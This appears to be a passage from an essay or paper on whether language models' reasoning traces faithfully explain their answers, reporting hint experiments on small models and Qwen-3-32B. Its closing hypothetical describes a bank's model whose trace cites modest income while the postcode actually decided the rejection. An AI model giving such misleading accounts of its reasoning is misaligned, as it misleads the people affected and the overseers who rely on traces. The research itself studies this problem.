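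With the professor's remark, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was above zero for all three small models on every dataset, though its size varied. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. The traces that Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote after seeing the metadata made the hinted answer less likely. These results show that a trace that omits the hint can still influence the answer, so it isn't always just a rationalisation. They don't show which part of the trace is responsible. If a trace ends by naming the hinted option, that line alone might account for the effect.

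Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a trace can help produce the answer without mentioning the hint, but it can still be a bad explanation. Suppose the bank's model sees the postcode, writes three sentences about the applicant's modest income, and rejects the application because of those sentences. The trace is part of how the postcode caused the refusal. But with a postcode from the rich district, the model would have approved an applicant with the same income, and an applicant who believed the trace would look for a better-paid job. Omitting a minor influence would only make the trace incomplete, but this trace replaces the deciding influence with a reason that made no difference, which gives the applicant a false account of what would have changed the decision.
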